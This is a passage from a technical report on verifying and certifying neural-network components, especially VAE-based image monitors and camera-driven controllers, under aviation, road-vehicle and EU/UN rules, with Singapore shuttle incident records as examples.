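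When Barrett and colleagues attacked the networks, they found larger margins than their bounds guaranteed, and they acknowledge that the bounds may often be loose. Smaller constants would improve the guarantee, but reconstructions suffered too much with constants below about 5, and networks with constants above about 10 were no more robust than ordinary VAEs.

Xu and colleagues compared the Lipschitz VAE with CIVET. On CIFAR-10 with disturbances of 8/255, the Lipschitz VAE had a certified error of 0.0267 and a clean error of 0.0112, compared with 0.0153 and 0.0062 for CIVET. On digits with ε = 0.3, the Lipschitz VAE had a slightly lower certified error (0.0486, compared with 0.0507), but its clean error was about 50% higher than CIVET's.

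### Closed loops with an artificial camera

These certificates cover a single pass through a VAE, but whether a bus stops in time depends on many passes and on how the brakes and road affect the bus between them. Closed-loop verification starts with a range of possible distances and speeds. It bounds the controller's commands for that range, then bounds the distances and speeds those commands could produce. It repeats the calculation from this new range, so any looseness in the bounds carries over into the next step.

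A camera prevents this calculation because no equation gives the image for a particular distance and speed. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established way to mathematically model the range of images a real system might encounter. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a generative network.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) applied formal verification to a controller for a small aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Their generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two random numbers, and outputs an image of 8 by 16 pixels. The generator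 and controller together form a network with 4 inputs instead of 128. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach from each one.

The verification proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees settles near the centreline within 16 seconds. It also identified the starting cells from which the aircraft cannot leave the runway. The result was inconclusive when the aircraft was near the edge and pointing outwards.

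This proof applies to an aircraft that sees the generator's images. The generator learned from 10,000 images of one 200-metre stretch of runway in a flight simulator. If it never produces a certain shadow or patch of wet tarmac, the proof doesn't cover how the controller responds to one. Katz and colleagues narrowed the range of the random numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 because images near the limits had visible flaws. This also reduced the set of images that the proof covers.

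Katz and colleagues checked the generator by searching for the generated image closest to each training image. They note that an exact match is unlikely, so the proof may cover none of the images that the simulator's camera produced. One remedy would be to prove safety for every generated image and all its neighbours within a distance d, and they suggest combining these two kinds of variation in future work. The proof would then transfer to the real aircraft if every real image lay within d of a generated image for the same position. Engineers can only estimate from samples whether this holds, and a large d would make the bounds loose.

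Katz and colleagues also suggest that a VAE's decoder could replace the GAN, but its random code would make the proof harder. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that random inputs have no physical meaning, so verifiers must give them wide ranges and end up considering far more images than the camera would produce. Their generator has no random input and produces exactly one image for each physical state. Its training gives extra weight to the pixels that affect the controller. On a simulated braking car and three standard control tasks, the resulting bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

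In a task where the controller balances a pole on a cart, the verifier still left 21.88% of the starting set undecided when it halved every dimension. Geng and colleagues reduced this to 8.18% by splitting the dimension that most changed the controller's actions. But their tighter proof covers a narrower range of conditions. If the state contains only distance and speed, the generator produces the same road, light and weather every time, so the proof doesn't cover the rain that caused the crash in the earlier braking test.

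### The size of networks that tools can handle

Verification researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 11 teams, 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems. The table shows part of the range.

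| Benchmark | Network parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 |
| Large photograph classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 |

The organisers set these problems, and a tool may run out of time on any of them. The time limits for the 21 image-generation problems average about 17 minutes. These problems, in which a GAN draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, are the closest to the camera models above. Their networks can be large partly because only five inputs vary. Bensalem and colleagues describe the same restriction more generally, saying that methods for proving robustness are limited either in the number of neurons or in the number of inputs that may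 change.

The verifier can also be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one. Ladner and colleagues also tightened the rules on rounding, because the old ones could in principle have accepted two contradictory answers. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but the computer in a vehicle rounds its results, which matters when a result lies very close to the limit. The tool in second place, Vibecheck, was written in two months with an AI coding assistant. A certifier would need evidence that such a tool is reliable before accepting its proofs.

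### The missing specification

Faster tools would not solve the problem of what to prove. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a formula for a car approaching a stop sign. The car is at position x with speed v, and the sign is at position m. The car's maximum braking is b, its maximum acceleration is A, and it makes a new decision at least every τ seconds. It may accelerate only if

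2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aτ² + 2τv)

A car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a sign it must not pass. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared or accelerate at 2, and it decides which to do every 0.1 seconds. It may accelerate only if the sign is at least 11.4 metres away. A computer can check a proof that a car obeying this rule never passes the sign, as long as the car behaves as the model assumes.

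However, the proof takes m as given, whereas a real car has to find the sign in a camera image. Nobody has a formula for which pixels show a stop sign or a pedestrian. Katz and colleagues met the same problem with the runway, where a direct proof would have required defining every image that looks like a runway. Bensalem and colleagues think conventional software can reach ultra-high reliability because it has specifications, and that machine learning is unlikely to, partly because it lacks them.

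Robustness to small disturbances is a popular property to verify, partly because it can be specified without defining a pedestrian. It requires the network to give nearly the same answer for x and for images close to x. But if the network fails to detect the pedestrian in x, a proof of robustness may only show that it also fails to detect that pedestrian in every similar image.

Fulton and colleagues suggest requirements that partly define correct vision. One example is object permanence, which means that a pedestrian visible in one frame should not vanish from the next without a reason. Such rules could catch some errors, although a network that never detected the pedestrian would still satisfy object permanence.

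Engineers can require a VAE monitor to stay silent for small changes to a given familiar image, and CIVET's bounds could help prove that it does. They cannot yet write the corresponding requirement that the monitor raise the alarm for unfamiliar images, because they lack a definition of which images are unfamiliar. In the braking bus, the controller that turns distance and speed into a braking command is the best candidate for a proof, because its inputs and its safety requirement are both expressed in physical quantities.

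## What aviation certification asks of a learned component

Two documents govern most of the certification evidence for aircraft software. SAE International's ARP4754B covers the development of whole aircraft systems, and RTCA's DO-178C covers the software in them. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA and EASA accept DO-178C as a means of compliance. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), applicants derive the software's requirements from those of the whole system.

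A runway-centreline tracker is a good test of this process. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, analyses one for uncrewed aircraft in a NASA project. A camera on the right wing photographs the runway. A network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its heading error in degrees. A simple hand-written controller turns the two numbers into steering commands. Suppose the applicant adds a VAE that scores how unfamiliar each image is, and a few lines of hand-written code that stop the aircraft when the score is too high.

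### Hazards and assurance levels

The system safety assessment begins with what the aircraft could do wrong, whatever the cause. A wrong estimate could steer it off the runway or into a waiting aircraft. A false alarm from the monitor could also stop it on a runway where another aircraft is about to land. Engineers can do this analysis for a neural network much as they would for hand-written code.

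They then assign each component a development assurance level according to the worst failure it could contribute to. Level A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor, and E for failures with no effect on safety. The level determines how much evidence the applicant must produce. It describes the rigour of the development process rather than a measured failure rate, although the whole system also has numerical targets, such as at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

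A network may not get past this step. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting no learned components at level A or B. This rules out the tracker if a wrong estimate could kill the passengers of another aircraft. An applicant might be able to justify level C or D for a small uncrewed aircraft rolling slowly along a closed runway.

ARP4754B sometimes allows a component a lower development assurance level if harm would require a second, independent component to fail as well. A VAE monitor is a poor candidate for this reduction because it uses the same camera as the tracker and learned from the same images, so a smear on the lens or a gap in the data could make both fail. EASA also does not lower the level merely because a network is part of a larger system.

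### Requirements and traceability

An applicant can specify the tracker's outward behaviour, for example by requiring its estimate to be within one metre of the true value on 99% of images from the approved conditions. DO-178C also calls for low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. Nobody can write these for the tracker, and the training images take their place.

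The code that runs the network is easy to trace to requirements. One requirement might be to multiply a layer's inputs by its weights and add up the results, and a reviewer can find the loop that does this. But the same loop could run a network that recognises cats. The tracker's behaviour comes from its weights, which don't trace to any requirement.

Once its weights are fixed, the tracker is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that such outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. The randomness is in training, as Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) stress in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by certification and machine-learning specialists. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a critical comparison of aviation certification with AI governance, argues that traceability assumes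 deterministic behaviour and that a trained network doesn't satisfy this assumption. The second claim is wrong for the tracker, but the paper is more convincing when it says that the requirements do not determine the network's behaviour.

### Structural coverage

DO-178C requires engineers to derive tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

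The written code stops the aircraft if the tracker is steering and either the VAE's score is too high or the camera reports a fault. Four tests achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) of this decision.

| Test | Tracker steering | Score too high | Camera fault | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Stop |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Continue |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Continue |
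| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Stop |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the tracker is steering, tests 1 and 3 only in the score, and tests 3 and 4 only in the camera fault. The result changes within each pair. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", test 1 would fail. Testing four of the eight possible combinations is enough to catch this kind of mistake.

Now take a neuron in the tracker, which computes

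h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x values are its inputs, the w values its weights and b a constant. The program has one loop that does this for every neuron, and its one decision is whether the sum is above zero. For a single photograph, the loop computes thousands of sums, some positive and some negative, so every statement runs and the decision comes out both ways. MC/DC is complete too, since the decision has only one condition. Bezzecchi and colleagues confirm that one test case can give 100% coverage.

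A network with random weights would almost certainly reach the same 100% coverage. Coverage measures which parts of the program ran, and the program is the same whether the network tracks centrelines well or badly. A closer equivalent would be to test every combination of neurons above and below zero. A network with 100 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations, and no requirement specifies which of them matter.

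MC/DC, which critics often cite as an obstacle to certifying networks, applies only at level A, where EASA does not yet admit them. Level C requires only statement coverage, which the tracker's code achieves when it processes the first photograph. The applicant therefore meets this requirement easily, and the certifier learns almost nothing about the tracker from it.

### EASA's learning assurance

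EASA's proposed replacement is learning assurance, a planned set of activities to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and work on both new inputs and slightly disturbed ones.

Conventional development follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts of the system. Learning assurance adds a second V, which makes a W. For the tracker, the work would go roughly like this:

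1. Engineers write the requirements for the network and its data processing, which they treat as one unit, the machine learning constituent. They also define its operational design domain, including runways, light, weather and speeds.
2. They collect images, check them, and divide them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. They train the network, choose a version and fix its weights.
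4. They test that version on the independent test images, which completes the first V.
5. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, following DO-178C for the software.
6. They check that the conversion has not degraded the network, and test it in the complete system.

Steps 5 and 6 are needed because developers train models on powerful computers with tools that are often unsuitable for an aircraft, and the small onboard computer may produce slightly different results. Objective LM-06 requires the applicant to show that these differences do no harm.

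The data objectives are more demanding. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA requires evidence that verification leaves no safety gaps in the operational design domain, and suggests dividing the domain into boxes and checking the data in each. If engineers list eight conditions for the tracker, such as sun height, rain, worn paint and distance from the centreline, and split each into five ranges, they get 5⁸, or 390,625, boxes. Ten images per box would come to about 3.9 million images, and each further condition would multiply that total by five. The boxes would still cover only the conditions the engineers had listed.

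Another objective, LM-04, requires quantified bounds on performance on new data. The statistical bounds published for VAE monitors and their encoders are too loose or bound the wrong quantity, so an applicant would have to rely mainly on tests. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine bounds with tests, and EASA has funded a research project, MLEAP, on practical methods.

EASA's explainability guidance covers two groups with different needs. Engineers and auditors need to trace and justify the network's behaviour, while pilots and other users need to understand its output in time to act on it. Heat maps that mark the influential parts of an image are one accepted technique. If nobody can fully explain the network, EASA expects additional safety measures. This concession is sensible, but the safety case then depends on those measures.

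### The FAA's approach

The FAA's 2024 roadmap gives principles but no detailed certification rules. Its first principle is to change existing processes only where they clearly don't work. Applicants and the FAA agree on new kinds of evidence case by case, in documents called issue papers.

Collins Aerospace has completed this process for a network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can show compliance.

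This precedent applies only in part to the tracker. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computation, so testers should be able to calculate the right answer for as many inputs as they like. No such algorithm exists for photographs of a runway. A simulator can supply the true position for each artificial image, but engineers would have to show that the results also hold for real images.

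The FAA has also explored a broader alternative to DO-178C, the Overarching Properties, which Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) describe in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*. An applicant would show that the intended behaviour is correctly and completely defined, that the implementation matches it, and that anything extra is harmless. This removes the need for line-by-line traces, but the applicant for the tracker would still have to show that the weights encode no unneeded behaviour. Tambon and colleagues add that the lack of a clear checklist makes the approach hard to enforce, and that few seem to have adopted it.

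### The joint standard and the rules in late 2026

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, since 2019. They began with a gap analysis of why the existing standards could not be relied on for AI, published as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*. The new standard adopts learning assurance and the W-shaped process, while ARP4754B and DO-178C remain in force alongside it.

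The ARP6983 / ED-324 standard is behind schedule. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides from SAE International and EUROCAE, reports about 1,800 comments on the first ballot and lists June 2026 as the publication target. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that the standard was still a draft on 2 October 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026 as the target, with supporting information and worked use cases to follow in mid-2027.

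EASA has moved from guidance towards rules. Its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* rulemaking task responds to the European Union's AI Act, and the task's first proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. EASA (2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, lists only the first proposal.

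| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published March 2024 as guidance | Mainly supervised learning before release; no level A or B |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Draft of June 2026; comments closed on 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal of November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised learning |
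| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning before release, up to level C |
| FAA roadmap | Published 2024 | Networks that stay fixed in service, starting with low-risk uses |

The tracker's level in this table depends on the human's role as well as on the software. EASA's Level 1 covers AI that assists a human, and Level 2 covers AI that acts under human oversight. An uncrewed aircraft that taxis with little or no human intervention belongs to Level 3 (advanced automation). Proposed Issue 3, still a draft, extends the guidance to such operations (EASA, 2026).

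EASA allows early applications under special conditions based on its concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's September 2026 paper does not mention any.

### The dispute over process and product

Regulators have a reasonable case for extending the old process instead of replacing it. EASA argues that some uses of AI could improve safety in ways that conventional methods can't, and that the amount of evidence required should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. The joint committee also argues for starting small. Its standard excludes the most critical functions and any learning in service, which limits the harm if the new methods prove weaker than hoped.

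The FAA itself objects that the draft joint standard concentrates on how developers work instead of evaluating the network they produce. It would prefer requirements for each system based on measurable properties of the finished network, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, its sensitivity to small input changes and the completeness of its data.

The objection has merit, because two training runs can follow the same process and produce networks that behave differently on unusual inputs. But measurements are also limited, because an expected error applies only to conditions like those in the test. The FAA's list partly accounts for this by requiring data that cover the whole range of valid inputs, which raises the problem of the 390,625 boxes again.

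*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* argues that neither the joint standard nor NPA 2025-07 contains a structural test for whether the document that governs an AI system is complete. Manufacturers worry more about cost. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that applicants may have to certify the same network twice, once for each authority, which could make some useful safety functions uneconomic.

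### NASA's analysis of the centreline tracker

He and Schumann assessed the tracker against EASA's 2021 guidance, whose objectives they sort into five groups: concept of operations, safety assessment, data, learning and risk mitigation. They used SYSAI, a tool that runs the tracker in the X-Plane flight simulator. The tool builds a statistical model of where the system works well, then selects the next test to improve that model as much as possible.

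They compared two networks supplied by the designers. The first was generally accurate but had a small bias on one side of the centreline. The second did better on that side but made large errors far out on the other. Both performed satisfactorily in complete runs down the runway because the controller tolerated their errors. A certifier who looked only at the networks' accuracy would have missed this, so the result supports testing the whole system as well as the network.

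The data analysis showed that one training set contained no cases where the aircraft enters the runway halfway along, because the images came from driving the simulated aircraft down the runway in the normal way. The objectives do not specify whether this gap is acceptable. The designers have to decide whether the aircraft will ever enter there, and collect more images if it might.

He and Schumann also moved a patch of dirt around the simulated lens. The first network mostly performed well but failed when the patch covered certain parts of the image. The second performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. They propose switching to the second network when dirt appears in a critical place. Another example rule switches networks only after image blur has lasted ten seconds. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, the speed in the study by Katz and colleagues, would roll 50 metres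 in that time. The delay prevents rapid switching back and forth, but an applicant would have to show that the first network remains safe during those ten seconds.

Each run takes about three minutes, so the 300 failure-free runs needed to support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence would take 15 hours. Those runs would have to be random, but SYSAI chooses tests for the information they provide. Its results show where the tracker is weak, but they are not a direct estimate of how often it would fail in service.

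He and Schumann say that SYSAI can address most of the objectives. That seems fair if it means SYSAI can find problems, but they do not claim that the tracker meets the objectives, and all the evidence comes from a simulator. The 2021 guidance was also written for Level 1, where AI assists a human, so it is a rather poor fit for an aircraft that steers itself.

### The VAE as the tracker's monitor

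The VAE fits these rules less well than the tracker. Delseny and colleagues define supervised learning as learning from labelled examples, and the tracker qualifies because each training image comes with the true position. The VAE is trained on the images alone, so it falls outside the first issue of ARP6983 / ED-324, although EASA's proposal would allow unsupervised learning.

Reconstruction error on familiar images is the wrong performance measure for the objectives, even if an applicant treats each image as its own label. A VAE that copied every image perfectly would be useless as a monitor, because it would reconstruct unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones. The applicant needs false-alarm and miss rates, and measuring the miss rate requires someone to collect and label unfamiliar images. A monitor trained on recorded mistakes, like the one Advani and colleagues built for a path planner,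 would be supervised and would fit the draft standard better.

The FAA calls a network's output inside the operational design domain intended behaviour, and its output outside that domain unintended behaviour. These definitions also cause difficulty for a monitor, which has to work both inside and outside the domain. If the domain excludes snow-covered runways, for example, the definitions class the monitor's alarm on one as unintended, even though the designer intended it. The applicant would therefore need to define a separate, wider domain for the monitor, and that domain has no natural boundary.

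Sampling is easier to deal with. EUROCAE describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic, which is true of a VAE that draws random codes in service but not of the fixed tracker. If 100 test images each trigger the alarm in 95% of draws, a tester who runs each image once will see all 100 alarms only about 0.6% of the time, so the software would usually fail a test that requires every alarm. The designer can avoid this by using the encoder's mean μ as the code, which gives the same image the same score every time, apart from rounding. Extra samples barely improved detection in Cai and colleagues' gearbox experiment, so giving up sampling should have little effect on detection.

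The remaining difficulty is that a VAE monitor is itself learned. The design by He and Schumann follows ASTM F3269, a standard for monitoring untrusted components at run time. The monitor in that design is conventional software that is certified separately, and its output is treated as trusted. It checks properties that simple code can calculate, such as how blurred the image is. A VAE's output depends on trained weights, so it raises the same questions as the tracker it is supposed to monitor.

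The National Academies make the same point about any detector that checks whether a machine is within its approved conditions. If the detector relies on machine learning, it will make errors too. They add that unsupervised methods learn only enough to capture the variation in their training data, so they can miss changes in features that did not vary there. If every training image showed fresh white paint, nothing in training would lead the VAE's code to represent the colour or wear of the line, and an alarm based on the code might not go off on a runway with faded markings.

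An applicant could still install the VAE as an extra alarm and claim no credit for it in the safety assessment. A missed detection would then leave the aircraft at least as safe as the assessment assumed, and the certifier would mainly have to examine false alarms. But the tracker would have to be acceptable without the VAE.

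## What the rules for autonomous buses and medical devices ask

Aviation authorities still keep learned components out of the most critical functions, but road authorities already allow self-driving shuttles to carry passengers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI. Road and medical regulators don't require manufacturers to explain a network's weights, so they have to accept other evidence.

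### Four standards for a driverless bus

The maker of a driverless bus can use four standards, which cover different sources of danger. ISO 26262, the motor industry's standard for functional safety, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic parts. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it matters, and how easily someone could prevent the harm. These ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with D the most demanding. A driver who feels the brakes weaken may still avoid a crash, but a driverless bus has nobody at the wheel, so the same fault can require a higher level.

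ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns hazards in a vehicle whose parts all work as designed. The crash in the simulated rain is a SOTIF problem because the perception network computed the function it had learned. In the standard's terms, the network had a performance insufficiency, and the rain was the triggering condition. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They can deal with a known hazard, for instance by adding images of heavy rain to the training set or by keeping the bus in the depot when it pours. They have to search for unknown hazards and then argue that few remain.

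ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. (ISO can publish a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard.) Much of it covers how developers specify, collect, check and divide their image data, and how they watch for problems after release.

UL 4600 covers the assurance case for the whole vehicle. The National Academies cite it as a good example of how to build such a case. The standard doesn't set a maximum failure rate or prescribe a particular road test.

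A VAE monitor that stays silent in heavy rain could come under any of the four, depending on the cause.

| Why the monitor stays silent | Main standard | What the manufacturer should do |
|---|---|---|
| A memory fault has changed some of the weights | ISO 26262 | Detect the fault and bring the bus to a safe state |
| The VAE works as designed but reconstructs rain well | ISO 21448 | Find the conditions that cause misses, then improve the monitor or restrict the bus's use |
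| Images of heavy rain slipped into the VAE's training set but not the perception network's | ISO/PAS 8800 | Control the content of both data sets and their relationship |
| The developers relied on the monitor after testing it only in a simulator | UL 4600 | Find better evidence or make a weaker claim |

The memory fault is the easiest to handle because a program can store a checksum of the weights and regularly check the weights against it, as it would for any other data. A checksum can't detect that a VAE reconstructs rain too well, since the weights are the ones the developers released. ISO 21448 gives developers a procedure for looking for such cases but no way to know when they have found them all.

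If the assurance case claims that the monitor will detect rain in time for the bus to stop, the developers could cite Cai and Koutsoukos's result of 92 detections in 92 simulated runs. An assessor could object that the rain in those runs increased gradually and that no water touched a real lens. UL 4600 helps expose this objection, but the developers still have to answer it with tests.

### Type approval in the European Union

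These standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer needs type approval to sell a vehicle in the EU. For this approval, a national authority checks the vehicle type against legal requirements. The main requirements for driverless vehicles are in Regulation 2022/1426. According to its recitals, the assessment "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios", so the European Commission ties those scenarios to defined uses, such as carrying passengers within a fixed area. The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management system, which is its procedures for finding and controlling risks.

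The regulation's indicative target is one death per ten million hours of operation. Showing this with 95% confidence by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 buses, each running 12 hours a day, would need more than four and a half years. The authority has to decide long before then, which is one reason it relies on scenarios and audits.

The figure of 1,500 is also the legal limit on how many driverless vehicles of one type can be registered in the EU each year. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared for the limit to be lifted for one use, automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. Driverless buses remain subject to the limit, which probably matters less to bus makers than to car makers.

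The valet-parking rules describe a scenario test in detail. The manufacturer declares the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers then place this object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve, at the top of a ramp and in the centre of a parking space. The car must stop, then drive on once they remove the object. The approval authority sets the pass mark and may demand further scenarios.

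The requirement to drive on helps judge a monitor, because a VAE that stopped the car at every unfamiliar shadow would pass the stopping part of each test but fail the rest. But eight passes prove little about a network. Even if the eight placements were random samples of everyday parking, they would show with 95% confidence only that the car fails less than about 31% of the time. Testing with a declared object that stands upright also leaves out the kind of case that the perception network got wrong in Aslam and colleagues' car park, where an actor lay on the ground.

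The March regulation also clarified how a manufacturer's safety management must cover any organisation involved in developing the driving system, for example through contracts or quality controls. This would matter for a company that used a VAE trained by someone else, as comma.ai did for its simulator. The company would need an arrangement with the VAE's developers, who may have no interest in one if they released the network as a free download.

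### The UN regulation

A UN forum on vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving in June 2026. One is a UN Regulation for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation for countries with different systems, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, says in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country that has signed the underlying agreement then starts its own process for adopting all or part of the technical regulation.

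The UN Regulation was not yet in force in late 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules should take effect in roughly a month. However, a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months, until around 30 January 2027, to object to the draft, provisionally numbered 185. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object.

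The draft applies to everything from cars to large buses. A co-chair of the drafting group said it relies more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests (session reports in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their simulators are credible, and vehicles must record safety-relevant data. The central criterion of the parallel technical regulation is that the system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026).

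This approach suits learned components better than a fixed list of tests, because a manufacturer can't train a network to pass a safety case. But it depends heavily on the people who judge that case. The draft sets competence requirements for approval authorities, but the UK delegate explained in the January session that these apply only to the authority that grants an approval, not to those that recognise it later. If one authority misjudges a VAE, the same bus could therefore end up on the roads of many countries. Guidance on what counts as adequate evidence was unfinished when the forum voted. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes a draft that still needed restructuring before a meeting in September.

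Monitoring in service has a weakness when the component is itself a monitor, because a miss leaves no alarm to investigate. After a false alarm, the log shows why the bus stopped or slowed down, but the manufacturer learns of a miss only if the bus then does something noticeably wrong or someone later searches the recordings for unusual scenes. Hodge and colleagues say that a system should keep checking its safety requirements in operation and log any violation that would invalidate the safety case. To do this, a VAE monitor needs a second source of information, such as a laser scanner that shows the distance estimates were wrong.

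The motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules but cautioned, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, that they are the start of a framework and not a final validation of the technology. GlobalAutoRegs' status report *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists urban shuttles among the vehicles that could require a separate category in future.

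### Singapore's shuttles

Self-driving shuttles began carrying passengers in Punggol, a district of Singapore, in 2026. The regulator, the Land Transport Authority (LTA), approved two operators, Grab and ComfortDelGro, for three routes there, and it publishes what goes wrong. ComfortDelGro's five-seat vehicles come from the Chinese company Pony.ai and serve a 12-kilometre route with seven stops. The service opened to invited passengers in April and to the public on 22 June (Wong, 2026, *ComfortDelGro begins free autonomous shuttle rides in Punggol*).

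Every driverless vehicle must pass a track test called Milestone One at a university test centre before it may use public roads. Testers check whether the vehicle stops for and steers around fixed and moving obstacles, makes emergency stops and obeys traffic rules, according to The Straits Times' *ComfortDelGro to test self-driving shuttles in Punggol* (2025). Road testing without passengers follows, partly to calibrate the sensors to local conditions. A safety operator rides along during testing and the first phase of public service, ready to take over.

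The published accounts don't mention a VAE in these shuttles, so they are evidence only about approval. But the test has the same limitation as the European scenarios, since it shows that the whole vehicle can handle chosen obstacles but not how its networks respond to other inputs.

The LTA's first quarterly report, from 4 December 2026, covers 189,300 kilometres driven between January and September, with no accident that injured or killed anyone. The Business Times' *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026* (2026) gives the rate for human drivers as 0.37 such accidents per million kilometres. At that rate, human drivers would average 0.07 accidents over the same distance and have about a 93% chance of causing none. To show with 95% confidence that the shuttles do better than the average driver, the operators would need about 8.1 million kilometres without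 such an accident. At the third-quarter pace of 98,700 kilometres, that would take about 20 years. The comparison also favours the shuttles, because the safety operators may have prevented accidents.

The LTA's descriptions of the seven incidents are more informative than the accident count. In two of them, a human driver hit a shuttle from behind, and the authorities found the shuttle not at fault. On 13 August, a Grab shuttle braked as it approached a green light, forcing two vehicles behind it to brake. The Straits Times' *What happened in the 7 incidents involving self-driving vehicles since July 2026* (2026) reports that the authorities classed this as a traffic violation, but doesn't give the technical cause. If a monitor's false alarm made the shuttle brake, the danger was to the people behind it, whom a monitor trained on forward-facing images doesn't account for.

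The most serious case happened on 5 November during testing of a new route. A Grab shuttle turned left at a green light while a woman and a girl were waiting at the crossing, and the girl stepped out. According to The Straits Times' *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S’pore roads* (2026), the recorded data showed that the shuttle had detected both pedestrians and tracked them continuously. The shuttle braked and steered away, and the safety operator did the same. Nobody was hurt, and Grab paused testing at all similar junctions while the review continued.

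A VAE monitor would probably not have helped here, because pedestrians at a crossing are a familiar sight and the shuttle's perception had worked. It is unclear whether the shuttle should have begun the turn, which is a question of prediction and planning. An approval based only on how well a monitor detects unfamiliar images would have missed this hazard.

The human fallback can also fail. In January, a ComfortDelGro vehicle responded to a small object it detected on the road during testing. The safety operator then took over the steering, and the vehicle hit a road divider during the takeover. CNA's *ComfortDelGro self-driving car hits road divider during testing in Punggol* (2026) reports the company's own account, not the result of an investigation. If this account is accurate, the software reacted correctly but unexpectedly, and the vehicle crashed because a person intervened. More sensitive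 monitors would create more situations like this.

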